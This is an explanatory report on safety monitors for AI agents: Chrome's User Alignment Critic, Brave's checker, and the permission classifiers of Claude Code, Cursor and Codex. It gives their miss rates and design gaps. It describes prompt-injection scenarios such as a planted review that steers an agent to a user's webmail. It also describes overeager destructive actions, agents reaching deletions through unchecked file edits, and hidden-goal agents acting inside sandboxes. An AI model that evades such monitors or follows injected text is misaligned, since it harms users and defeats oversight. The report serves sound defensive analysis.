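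Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, described the design shortly before the launch, using the example of shopping for a T-shirt. In a version with some invented details, the user asks for a blue cotton T-shirt under $30. The agent's main model, the planner, searches a clothing store, opens a product page with customer reviews, adds a shirt to the cart and goes to the checkout. Any of these pages could contain a prompt injection, and the planner has to read them to do its job. Google trains Gemini on known attacks and steers it to favour the user's instructions over text on the page, but Parker still calls the planner inherently vulnerable.

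### The User Alignment Critic

Before Chrome carries out an action chosen by the planner, a separate model compares the action with the user's goal. Google calls this model the User Alignment Critic and builds it with Gemini, so it may miss some of the same problems as the planner. If the planner proposes to click "Add to cart" for a suitable shirt, the critic should approve. If an action doesn't serve the user's goal, the critic vetoes it and sends feedback to the planner, which makes a new plan. After repeated failures, the planner can hand the task back to the user.

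Like MobileGrail's guard, the critic sends corrections, but it receives only metadata about the proposed action, while MobileGrail's guard receives the screen. Google hasn't published what the metadata contains, though it would presumably need to include at least the type of action and the site.

Parker traces the critic partly to the dual-LLM pattern, in which one model reads untrusted text but can't act, and another directs the actions without reading that text. But in Chrome, the planner both reads pages and proposes actions, and Google keeps only the critic away from the pages.

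### What the critic gains and loses by not seeing the page

A review on the shirt's product page might tell shopping assistants to open the customer's email and forward the latest receipt to claim a discount, and add that the store's security team has approved this step. If the planner follows these instructions, it will propose opening the user's webmail. A monitor that read the review might be misled by the claim of approval too. The critic receives only the request for a T-shirt and the proposal to open a mail site, so it has good reason to veto the action.

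The attacker can't use the review to argue with the critic. Disguising the instruction as ordinary page text doesn't help either, although it made attacks much harder for the models in the BrowseSafe tests to detect.

A product page with no planted instruction could still have a pre-ticked box that signs the buyer up for a clothing club at $15 a month. If the planner proposes the same click on "Add to cart", the critic will approve it unless the metadata includes the box, because the click fits the request. A monitor that reads the screen could notice the charge. MobileGrail's guard similarly needs to see the WhatsApp screen to check Daniel's number.

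Missing context can also cause false blocks. If a store gives a discount code only to people who join its newsletter, the planner may propose entering the user's email address in the sign-up form. To a monitor that can't see the page, this step looks unrelated to buying a shirt. The planner could explain the connection, but its explanation might repeat something an attacker planted.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) offers a possible compromise, although it hides content from the agent instead of from a checker. Website owners mark the untrusted parts of their pages, such as reviews, and the agent sees placeholders there. When it needs something from a hidden part, a separate, quarantined model reads that part and returns structured data instead of the original text. A critic could receive the total price, or a yes or no on recurring charges, in the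 same way. A number can't contain an argument that sways the critic, though planted text might still make the quarantined model return the wrong number. Parker rules out only "unfiltered" web content for the critic, so Chrome may already do something similar, but Google hasn't described it.

Hiding the page from the critic would also suit a small local model, which would only have to read a few lines and answer yes or no. That should be much faster than MobileGrail's check. But Google hasn't reported whether a model small enough for a phone could make the judgment well.

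### The second model in Brave

The browser company Brave has a similar check in its AI browsing feature, which users can switch on for early testing. A second model, the alignment checker, receives Brave's instructions, the user's request and the agent's response, and judges whether the response matches what the user wanted. Like Google, Brave does not give the checker the raw web page.

Brave concedes that a page can still attack the checker by manipulating what the agent writes in its response. In the T-shirt example, the planted review could make the agent write that the user had already agreed to forward the receipt. Chrome's metadata probably leaves less room for such arguments, as does the prose-free input of Anthropic's classifier. But Parker claims only that web content can't poison the critic "directly", and a web address or product name can also contain an attacker's words.

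When the checker flags an action, Brave warns the user and asks for permission, whereas Chrome first has the planner try again. A false alarm in Brave therefore means the user has to decide whether to allow the action. In Chrome it may cause only a delay, but a hijacked planner also gets feedback that might help it find an action the critic will approve.

Brave also runs the agent in a separate browser profile without the user's usual cookies and logins, a protection that doesn't depend on either model. If the planted review sends the agent to the user's webmail, it finds a login page instead of receipts, unless the user has already signed in there from the same profile. Brave keeps the profile and its data after a session ends, so if the user signs in to an account for one task, the agent may still have access to it in later ones.

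Brave doesn't say where the checker runs, but it probably runs in the cloud. Brave names Claude Sonnet, a cloud model, among the models it uses, and its help page lists support for locally hosted models as a future addition. Brave hasn't published detection or false-positive rates for the checker.

### Limiting which sites the agent can use

Browsers already enforce a same-origin policy, which generally stops code on one site from reading another site's data. An origin is the combination of a protocol, host name and port, and roughly corresponds to one website. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) treats each site as a separate trust zone with its own private data.

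An agent can cross these boundaries without breaking the browser's rules, by reading something on one site and typing it into another. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) tested agentic browsers on a benchmark built for this problem and found that the traditional same-origin policy doesn't prevent unauthorized transfers. The danger is greater when the agent works in a browser where the user is already logged in. Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* warns that Gemini can share the user's information with websites while carrying out a task.

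Chrome gives each session two lists of origins, one read-only and one read-writable. The agent may read sites on both lists, but it may click and type only on those on the read-writable list. For the T-shirt, the clothing store would be read-writable, and a site that compares fabrics could be read-only. If an embedded frame, such as an advertisement, comes from an origin on neither list, Chrome doesn't send its contents to the model, so an injection in the frame never reaches the planner.

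If the planner wants to open a site that isn't on the lists, a variant of the critic decides whether the site is relevant before Chrome loads it. The same check applies when a page redirects the browser to a new site. These decisions don't depend on web content, so the planted review can't directly influence a decision to add the user's webmail. But they still depend on a model's judgment, and a variant of the critic may make the same mistakes as the critic.

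The lists also can't stop misuse of a site the task requires. If the clothing store lets customers post reviews, an injection could cause the agent to post the user's home address there. The agent needs write access to the store to fill the cart, so another of Chrome's checks, such as the critic or a request for confirmation, would have to prevent the post.

Parker wrote in December 2025 that Chrome would start with a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable list. That version would let the agent also type on any site it only needed to read. In *Future Mode Part 2*, an August update for businesses, Berschadski (2026) again describes limiting the agent to relevant sites but doesn't say whether Chrome has added the read-only list.

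A separate fixed rule limits the web addresses that the model writes itself to known, public ones. Loading an address sends its full text to the site, so an agent could leak the user's street by opening something like "shop.example/?note=12-elm-street". The rule should exclude an address that the model has just made up from private data, and Chrome can apply it without judging whether the planner has an innocent reason for the address. Google doesn't explain how Chrome determines which addresses are known and public.

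### When Chrome asks the user

The agent should stop before paying for the T-shirt. In Parker's illustration, it asks the user to take over at the payment page. Tabriz describes the same behaviour in the launch announcement, *The new era of browsing*. Auto browse can find items, add them to a cart within a budget and apply discount codes, but it pauses before making a purchase or posting on social media.

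Chrome uses fixed rules for some of these pauses. It checks a list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services, and asks the user before the agent opens one. It also asks before Google's password manager signs the agent in, and it doesn't give the model the password. For purchases, messages and other consequential actions, Chrome has to recognize that the action is sensitive, and Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause".

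According to Google's help page, the agent may ask the user to take over to finish a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. It aims to ask for confirmation before it sends a message, changes the user's data or submits a form. The page also warns that these safeguards don't guarantee protection. Berschadski makes the stronger claim that Chrome requires human approval before any high-stakes action. The help page seems the safer guide to what a user can expect, since the software can't ask about an action it fails to recognize as sensitive.

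Taking over protects the user better than approving a description of the action. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) points out that approval offers no security if an attacker has influenced that description. For example, a prompt could list a $24 T-shirt and leave out the monthly club. Someone who completes the purchase on the store's own page at least has a chance to see the box.

More prompts wouldn't necessarily make users safer, as Claude Code's approval requests showed. For this reason, Brave decided against asking for permission site by site. Chrome also keeps a work log of the agent's steps, and users can stop the task at any point. According to Berschadski, Chrome's history now marks pages that the agent opened in the background. That helps someone reconstruct what happened but doesn't undo a payment.

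### The page classifier and where the checks run

A classifier checks every page the agent sees for prompt injection. Like BrowseSafe, it runs at the same time as the planner. If it finds an instruction that targets the model and conflicts with the user's goal, Chrome blocks actions based on that content. The planner may have read the planted review by then, but the agent hasn't yet opened the webmail. Parker acknowledges that the classifier can't flag everything that might influence the planner.

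Google's descriptions leave the location of most of these checks open:

| Part of the system | How it decides | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Gemini model | Cloud |
| User Alignment Critic | Gemini-based model | Not stated |
| Choice of relevant sites | Variant of the critic | Not stated |
| Enforcement of site limits | Fixed rules | At least partly in the browser, on the device |
| Check on model-written addresses | Fixed rule | Not stated |
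| Confirmations | Fixed rules and models | Chrome enforces the pause; location of the models not stated |
| Prompt-injection classifier | Classifier | Not stated |

Google uses the name Gemini for both cloud models and a small on-device model, so the name doesn't show where a model runs. Parker mentions on-device AI alongside the page classifier, but that AI detects ordinary scams aimed at people, not injections aimed at agents. Chrome is therefore good evidence that a browser can enforce limits on a cloud agent, but it doesn't yet provide evidence that a local model can judge the agent's actions.

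It is also unclear how well the checks work. Google runs automated tests of the agent on malicious sites, using attacks that researchers wrote and language models then varied. Developers judge each change by the share of attacks that succeed. But neither Parker nor Berschadski gives that share, a miss rate for the critic or classifier, or the number of harmless tasks the two interrupt. Google offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for breaching the agent's security boundaries, which may uncover flaws but doesn't measure how common they are.

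### Gemini Nano: a local model that reports to a remote check

Chrome's scam detection used a model on the user's device. Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025) introduced it in *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* to detect pages where scammers claim the visitor's computer has a virus and try to sell unnecessary repairs or gain remote access. It didn't judge an agent's actions, but it shows how a small local model and a larger remote system can share the work.

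Suppose that an advertisement on the way to the T-shirt opens one of these pages. It fills the screen and tries to lock the keyboard. The check then had four steps:

1. Chrome noticed a warning sign, such as the page's use of the function that locks the keyboard.
2. Gemini Nano, the small model on the device, read the page and extracted signals such as its apparent purpose.
3. Chrome sent these signals to Safe Browsing, Google's remote service for detecting dangerous sites.
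4. Safe Browsing combined the signals with other information about the site and made the decision. If it judged the page likely to be a scam, Chrome displayed a warning.

The local model never made the final decision. Its summary let Safe Browsing use the page's content without receiving the full text. Chrome sent the summary only for people who had turned on Enhanced Protection, the stronger of Safe Browsing's two modes.

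Bawa and colleagues give two reasons for running the model on the device, where it can check the same page the visitor sees, at the same time. The average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes, so it may disappear before Google's crawlers find it. Scammers can also show crawlers a harmless page in place of the scam page that visitors see.

Running the model took computing resources, so Chrome used it sparingly, limited the amount of text it processed, capped its use of the graphics processor and ran it in the background. TrendAI's *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* puts the size of Chrome's on-device model at 4.27 GB. The initial trigger reduced how often the model ran, but Gemini Nano never checked pages that didn't set it off. For example, a fake clothing store that takes payment and ships nothing might not need to lock the visitor's keyboard, so it might not set off the trigger.

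The local model also read whatever the scammer had put on the page. Bawa and colleagues list prompt injection as a possible way to defeat the model, and they were working with researchers on solutions. Google later avoided this problem in the User Alignment Critic by hiding web content from it, but a scam detector has to read the page.

In October 2026, Google announced that it had moved this detection to a larger Gemini model on its servers. According to the announcement, reposted as *Google Chrome latest defenses against evolving web scams*, Google wanted to reach everyone with Enhanced Protection, since the local version worked only on supported devices. It also wanted to cover more kinds of scam, such as fake antivirus software and fake browser updates. The larger model estimates which brand a page represents, what the page is for and how likely it is to be a scam, but Safe Browsing still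 makes the final decision.

The page text still comes from the visitor's browser, so the new system should keep much of the advantage against sites that show crawlers different content. The text now leaves the device, but Google limits this to pages with strong signs of a scam and promises not to keep the text or train models on it. Gangwar (2026), in *Chrome can now share your clipboard data with Google servers*, notes that some users had mistaken the local model's file for malware, but that the remote model may raise privacy concerns.

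In *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users*, Rijo (2026) calls the move a reversal of the 2025 design. Google found that a local model left out some of the users it wanted to protect, and anyone who wants to put a monitor on every phone or laptop may face the same problem. The move isn't evidence that the local model detected scams badly. Google calls the feature successful but has published no detection rate for either version.

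Google says that Enhanced Protection makes users "ten times safer" than the standard mode, up from twice as safe in its 2025 post *How we’re using AI to combat the latest scams*. *Chrome flags malicious commands that scammers pass off as fixes* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the new figure compares the average number of warnings users see in each mode. That average includes false alarms and takes no account of missed scams. Chrome has also begun to show a softer warning on sites that Google is less sure about, which will add to the count even when the site is harmless.

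## Claude Code and Cursor: classifiers that approve commands

Coding agents have the best-documented checks on an agent's actions in wide use. The agent's model runs in the cloud, but its commands run on the developer's computer, much as a phone agent's taps take effect on the phone. The classifiers that check these commands also run remotely. Claude Code's is a cloud model far too large for a phone, and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, runs its classifier on its own servers. Their error rates show how well capable models can do this job, and a small on-device model would probably do worse.

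### Which commands reach the classifier

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves actions in place of the user. Suppose a developer asks the agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work in a shared code project. The agent searches the project's files, edits a cleanup script in the project folder, then proposes a command that would delete several branches from a server colleagues also use.

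Of these three steps, the classifier checks only the deletion. Reading and searching files can't change anything, so Claude Code allows them. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because the developer can review and undo them with version control. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

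The user's own rules apply before the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation, a rule that forbids a command always blocks it, and a narrow rule such as "allow this test command" usually lets the command run without a check. But auto mode suspends very broad allow rules, because a rule allowing every command that starts with "python" would let the agent run almost any code without the classifier checking it.

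### A quick answer, then a reasoned one

The classifier first answers with one word, block or allow, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it allows the branch deletion, the command runs. Otherwise, the same model checks the same input again, this time reasoning before it answers, and the second answer determines whether the command runs. Only the final instruction differs between the two checks, so the server can reuse nearly all the processing from the first.

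Anthropic tried removing the user's messages from the classifier's input, along with the agent's prose and tool results. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The classifier's instructions list more than twenty kinds of dangerous action, such as sending internal data to outsiders or turning off logging. They tell the classifier to judge what a command would do rather than how it looks. If the agent runs a script it wrote, the classifier should judge the script's contents, which it can find among the agent's earlier actions. It should also treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized, so a request to clean up branches doesn't authorize deleting a batch of them from a shared server.

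In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for each stage, counted per action:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 from real use) | Overeager actions missed (52 from real use) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoned check cleared about 95% of the false alarms, but it also cleared about 11% of the overeager actions that the quick check had correctly flagged. It receives only flagged actions, so it can reduce false alarms but can't catch overeager actions that the quick check missed.

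The tradeoff seems worthwhile for long sessions. With a false-block rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 200 harmless actions that need checking has roughly a 55% chance of at least one false block, if errors are independent. At a rate of 8.5%, the same session would have about 17 false blocks on average.

The 17% miss rate is much less certain than the other figures for the full system. It corresponds to about 9 of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the actions from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

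### What happens after a block

When the classifier refuses an action, Claude Code tells the agent to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. In the branch example, the agent might delete only the developer's local copies, or ask which server branches to delete. In most sessions, the agent now receives the name of the rule it broke, such as "Data Exfiltration", instead of a written explanation. Claude Code also blocks the action if the classifier returns no usable verdict, for example because the check timed out.

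The user can lift many blocks by approving the action in a message, but the message has to name what makes the action dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" isn't enough to approve a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history. The user has to name the branch, and the approval normally covers one action. This strictness is consistent with the March tests, in which vague consent explained most of the misses.

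Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push until I've reviewed it". The classifier rereads these limits at every check, but a limit can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

### Whether people do better

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate a substantial improvement on running the agent with no checks, but arguably a step back from reading every command carefully. Few people seem to read that carefully. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests that they do object when asked fewer, larger questions.

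Many users avoid the prompts. By June, almost half of Claude Code's command-line users had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks turned off. OpenAI saw similar habits among its own staff.

To compare people with the classifier directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a coding environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the prompt never caused anything dangerous to run. The classifier judged the same 1,053 commands.

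| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the classifier blocked 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone. Testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

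The result is good evidence that a person who clicks through dozens of prompts offers little protection. It is weaker evidence about developers at work, because the testers had no code or data of their own to lose. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas many of the classifier's known misses involve actions that the user might have meant to allow. Anthropic commissioned and published the study about its own product, and it gives no false-positive rate for either side.

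Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience or the kind of work they did.

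### Attacks on the classifier

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the coding environment, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard work that the developer hasn't saved to version control.

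Apollo retested the classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, including those shared with Anthropic, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks suggests that the additional facts help in general, but Anthropic doesn't report whether the stronger version also blocks more harmless work.

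In another test, Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence for the classifier, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models without auto mode.

The same test gives better evidence for the reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded without the reviewer and 5.83% with it. The attack designers had tuned them against an older Claude model, and OpenAI updated its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results. The developer Simon Willison (2026) responded that he would like to believe the Claude results but wanted more independent confirmation. Later red-teaming has shown that attackers can still get harmful actions past classifiers of this kind.

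### Dangerous edits that skipped the check

In April 2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) reported the first independent test of auto mode. The researchers gave Claude Code 128 requests to delete branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Many were deliberately ambiguous. For example, one was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when the system also held a similarly named job that belonged to someone else. For each request, the researchers had a fixed list of what the agent was allowed to change.

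The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected things outside the list. Auto mode let 115 of those through.

| Unsafe actions | Number | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the classifier | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| Project edits that skipped it | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

The skipped actions were edits to files in the project folder. In these simulated systems, such files listed the running jobs or stored objects. The agent edited the list because it couldn't find the usual deletion command, not because it was trying to evade the check. Removing an entry had the same effect as deleting the object, but Claude Code treated the edit as routine coding.

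These 51 edits account for 44% of the missed actions. Even if the classifier had caught all of them, the overall miss rate would still have been 45%, because it missed most of the unsafe actions it did examine. It also blocked about 32% of the harmless actions it examined. Auto mode raised the share of tasks that the agent completed safely only from 29.7% to 32.8%.

Ji and colleagues built the test to be difficult, so its rates don't contradict Anthropic's figures from ordinary work. They used a single agent model and ran each request once. But some real projects keep files that control servers or cloud storage, and in November auto mode still allowed most edits inside the project folder without review.

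The classifier may have missed unsafe actions because it relied on how sweeping a command looked. Deleting one branch, for example, looks routine even if the branch belongs to a colleague. The classifier missed 94% of unsafe actions when the request named one target and 78% when it covered a broad range. Part of this difference comes from the mix of tasks, so the evidence is only suggestive.

### Misses caused by unstated limits

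Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later explained many of the misses on this benchmark in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and the open-source coding agent Qwen Code. The checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the out-of-scope actions. But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke only limits that appeared in neither the user's request nor the agent's tool results. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the agent proposed to delete another person's.

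The researchers then added one sentence to each request that stated the limits, such as permission to delete only files in the development area that belong to Alex and to one component. They reran the same checkers on the same recorded actions. The table shows errors per action.

| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | Harmless blocked, original request | Harmless blocked, limits stated |
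|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, whereas adjusting a threshold usually reduces one and increases the other. Stating the limits also helped the agents, none of which proposed an out-of-scope action when they repeated the tasks.

Some of the original misses were the classifier's fault, even though nobody had stated the limits. Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat the agent's own choices as unauthorized, so it should have blocked deletions when the agent had guessed whose files to delete. The classifier was also inconsistent: on three occasions, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 out-of-scope actions in Claude Code.

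A stronger checker didn't solve the problem. Codex missed 77 of 84 actions with its usual checker and 82 with a more capable OpenAI model. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 with Claude Opus 5.5, but only because Opus refused to complete the reasoned check and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On tasks with planted instructions, Claude Code with Opus blocked 134 of 224 harmless actions, up from 23.

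The stated limits came from the benchmark's own answers, so they were always complete and correct. Real users will forget some limits and get others wrong, and Yang, Zhou and colleagues didn't test what happens then.

### Cursor: a small cloud model that can read files

Cursor introduced its Auto-review in May 2026. The company wanted a small model because the agent has to wait for the classifier's verdict before continuing. Cursor's *Run Modes* documentation page lists Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the current classifier and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku as the fallback. Both are small compared with the models that write the code. However, Cursor runs the classifier on its servers, and its results don't show that a phone-sized model could do the same job.

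Auto-review first allows any command on the user's trusted list. It then tries to run other shell commands in a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses they can reach. Only calls that can't run there go to the classifier.

Unlike Claude Code's classifier, Cursor's can open files on the user's machine, search the project and list folders before it decides. This helps with a command like "python script.py", which doesn't show what the script does. Reading the script should catch dangers hidden in a file that the agent didn't write. But the file's author may have planted text there to persuade the classifier. Anthropic avoids this risk by withholding tool results from its classifier.

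Gomes and McPeak describe how Cursor tested the classifier in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. They took about 12 hours of the company's own coding sessions, removed repeated common actions and labelled the remaining 6,122 cases. Ordinary work contained too few dangerous actions, so they added synthetic cases of agents reading secrets, changing live data or following untrusted instructions. They also ran cases repeatedly. Mixed results for the same action, such as six approvals and four blocks, usually meant the written policy was unclear.

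Contrary to expectations, models that reason less were not always faster. A model that struggled to understand the policy or the command could take longer, write more and still reach a worse answer. The best choice was a small model with enough reasoning to reach a clear decision. Shorter reasoning did save time for MobileGrail, so developers probably have to measure how much reasoning works best for each model.

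The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. When it blocks one, it sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can often narrow the action or choose a safer tool. Cursor asks the user only if the agent still considers the action justified. About 7% of chats in this mode have at least one interruption. Some large customers had previously seen around 40% of actions blocked.

These figures show that the system rarely blocks the agent, but they don't measure how safe it is, because the 4% includes both correct and mistaken blocks, and Gomes and McPeak don't publish a miss rate or a false-positive rate. Cursor describes its run modes as best-effort guardrails, not a hard security boundary.

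### Codex: reviewing only what leaves the sandbox

OpenAI's Codex relies even more on a sandbox. By default, the agent can read files, edit the project and run local commands without approval, but it can't reach the network or write elsewhere. With Auto-review, released in April 2026, a second Codex agent decides in place of the user when the first asks to go beyond those limits.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user, whereas manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times.

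Their reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking, a large cloud model, set to a low level of reasoning. They report these results:

- The reviewer approved 99.1% of requests from real use that users had also approved. This implies a false-positive rate of about 0.9% per reviewed action, assuming that the users were right to approve.
- It denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions.
- It denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases that involved running an attacker's code or stealing data. Including destructive deletions and tampering lowered the figure to 90.2%, although the researchers often agreed that the missed cases weren't serious.
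- On a hard monitoring benchmark, it caught 96.1% of trajectories, but a trajectory counted as caught if the reviewer rejected any one of its actions.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI is describing its own product here. Yang, Zhou and colleagues found much higher miss rates, but they tested a later version with a different reviewer, GPT-5.6 Luna, and used requests that left out the limits.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run its own read-only checks. It therefore has more evidence than Claude Code's classifier but is also more exposed to misleading text. OpenAI's red-teaming found that the reviewer could sometimes be misled into approving commands.

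When the reviewer denies an action, it sends the agent the reason. Codex adds an instruction not to pursue the same result by a workaround. After three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, Codex stops the agent's current turn. As with Chrome's critic, unlimited feedback could help a hijacked agent get past the reviewer. A user can override a denial for one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer can still deny it.

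The reviewer never sees what the agent does inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent with a hidden goal could do harm there, or make a harmless-looking request to leave the sandbox. They don't present Auto-review as protection against such an agent.

### What a small local model could keep

Ordinary software handles many of these steps and could run on any device. A local monitor could use fixed rules for commands that are always safe or always forbidden, block an action when the classifier returns no verdict, tell the agent why it blocked an action, and stop the agent after repeated blocks. A small model would make more mistakes than a large one, so letting the agent recover from a false block would matter even more.

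Sending fewer actions to the model would also save time. If only 7.2% of actions needed a check, as in OpenAI's snapshot, a task with 20 actions would need one or two checks. At MobileGrail's average speed, checking would take about seven seconds instead of 101. But a phone has no general way to undo a payment or a sent message, as version control does for code edits. A developer would have to choose the exemptions carefully, since Ji and colleagues found dangerous actions among edits that Anthropic had considered routine.

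The quick check suits slow hardware, because the model has to produce only one word. If the same model performs both checks, the phone can also reuse its processing of the input in the second check. But a one-word answer can't include an update to a record like MobileGrail's, so software would have to maintain the record.

Another arrangement would run a small model on the device for the quick check and leave the reasoned check to a larger cloud model. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built something close to this before auto mode existed. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Nuro's prototype sent each action to a small model, which approved the routine 90% and passed sensitive ones to a person. Vorwerck gives no error rates and doesn't say where the model ran. The 6.6% miss rate of Claude Code's quick check doesn't apply to such a design, because that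 check uses a large model. If a small model missed more, no later step would catch those actions.

A small model needs training on actions to judge them, so an injection scanner can't simply take over the quick check. *Parallax* (2026) took a small classifier trained to spot planted instructions in text and tested it on 50 harmless actions, such as writing files and sending emails. The classifier wrongly blocked 14 of them, often with complete confidence. Passing the action types it misjudged to a more capable evaluator removed the false blocks.

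Removing the agent's prose should help a small model, since it also shortens the input. Removing tool results is riskier. Even after Yang, Zhou and colleagues stated the limits, checkers without tool results missed 60% of the out-of-scope job cancellations, because the command contained only a job number. With them, the miss rate fell to 4%. A local monitor has an advantage here, because it can look up the owner of a file or the recipient of a payment without sending the information to another company.

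Judging vague consent seems to depend much more on the model. Trębacz and colleagues report that more powerful models were better at recognising both risk and the user's intention, but give no figures. Yang, Zhou and colleagues found no consistent benefit from stronger models, but they mostly compared large cloud models. The difference can be large at sizes closer to what a phone can hold. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested models on pairs of cases that contain the same operation with different authorization. A Qwen model with nine billion parameters judged both cases correctly in 4 of 24 pairs, while one with 27 billion did so in 23.

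Training can make up for some of this, since the much smaller MobileGrail guard judged most of the similar pairs in its own test correctly. Explicit limits would leave the model less to infer. Before starting a payment, a phone could ask the user to confirm one recipient and a maximum of $30, and ordinary software could enforce both. Claude Code does something similar when the agent tries to delete a folder whose name is stored in a variable that the classifier can't resolve. The classifier blocks the command until the agent writes out the exact path or the user names it.

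Qwen Code would be a convenient place to test these ideas. Its documentation page *Auto Mode* describes the same two-stage check, but Qwen Code runs the check on whichever fast model the user has configured. A developer could configure a small model and compare its misses with those of the cloud models on the same recorded actions.

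## Windows and Android: containing agents and protecting the monitor

Claude Code, Cursor and Codex each have their own checks, but an operating system can set limits for every agent on a device. An agent can't open a file or start an app without going through the operating system. Most of the limits Microsoft and Google describe are containment, meaning fixed rules about what an agent can access that don't depend on a model's judgment. These rules can also protect a local monitor from the agent it checks, since both run on the same machine.

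### Separate accounts on Windows

A program on a PC normally has the same access as the person who started it, so a coding agent can read its user's tax returns. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes giving each agent its own account. Windows already separates the accounts of family members who share a PC, using access control lists that record who may open each file. The agent's account starts with few permissions, and the user shares files with it much as they would with another person.

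Microsoft first tried this with Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that clicks, types and scrolls in Windows apps. The agent works in a separate session with its own desktop while the user does something else. As of December 2025, according to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the feature was off by default and only an administrator could turn it on. An agent could request access to six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. The user could choose to always allow access, never allow it, or be asked each time.

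That choice covered all six folders together. Someone who wanted help sorting photos would also give the agent access to any bank statements in Documents. By default, the agent could also use every app installed for all users of the PC.

### Execution Containers

In June 2026, Microsoft announced a more flexible system called Microsoft Execution Containers, or MXC. A developer lists the files and network addresses that an agent needs, and Windows blocks everything else while the agent runs. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes several degrees of separation:

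| Option | What separates the agent from the user | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Process isolation | Limits on the files and network addresses that a program can reach | Early preview to follow shortly |
| Session isolation | A separate account, desktop, clipboard and input devices | Early preview to follow shortly, at first without an interactive desktop |
| Micro-VM | A small virtual machine, which the processor's hardware helps to isolate | Planned |
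| Windows 365 for Agents | A separate PC in Microsoft's cloud | Available, with MXC support planned |

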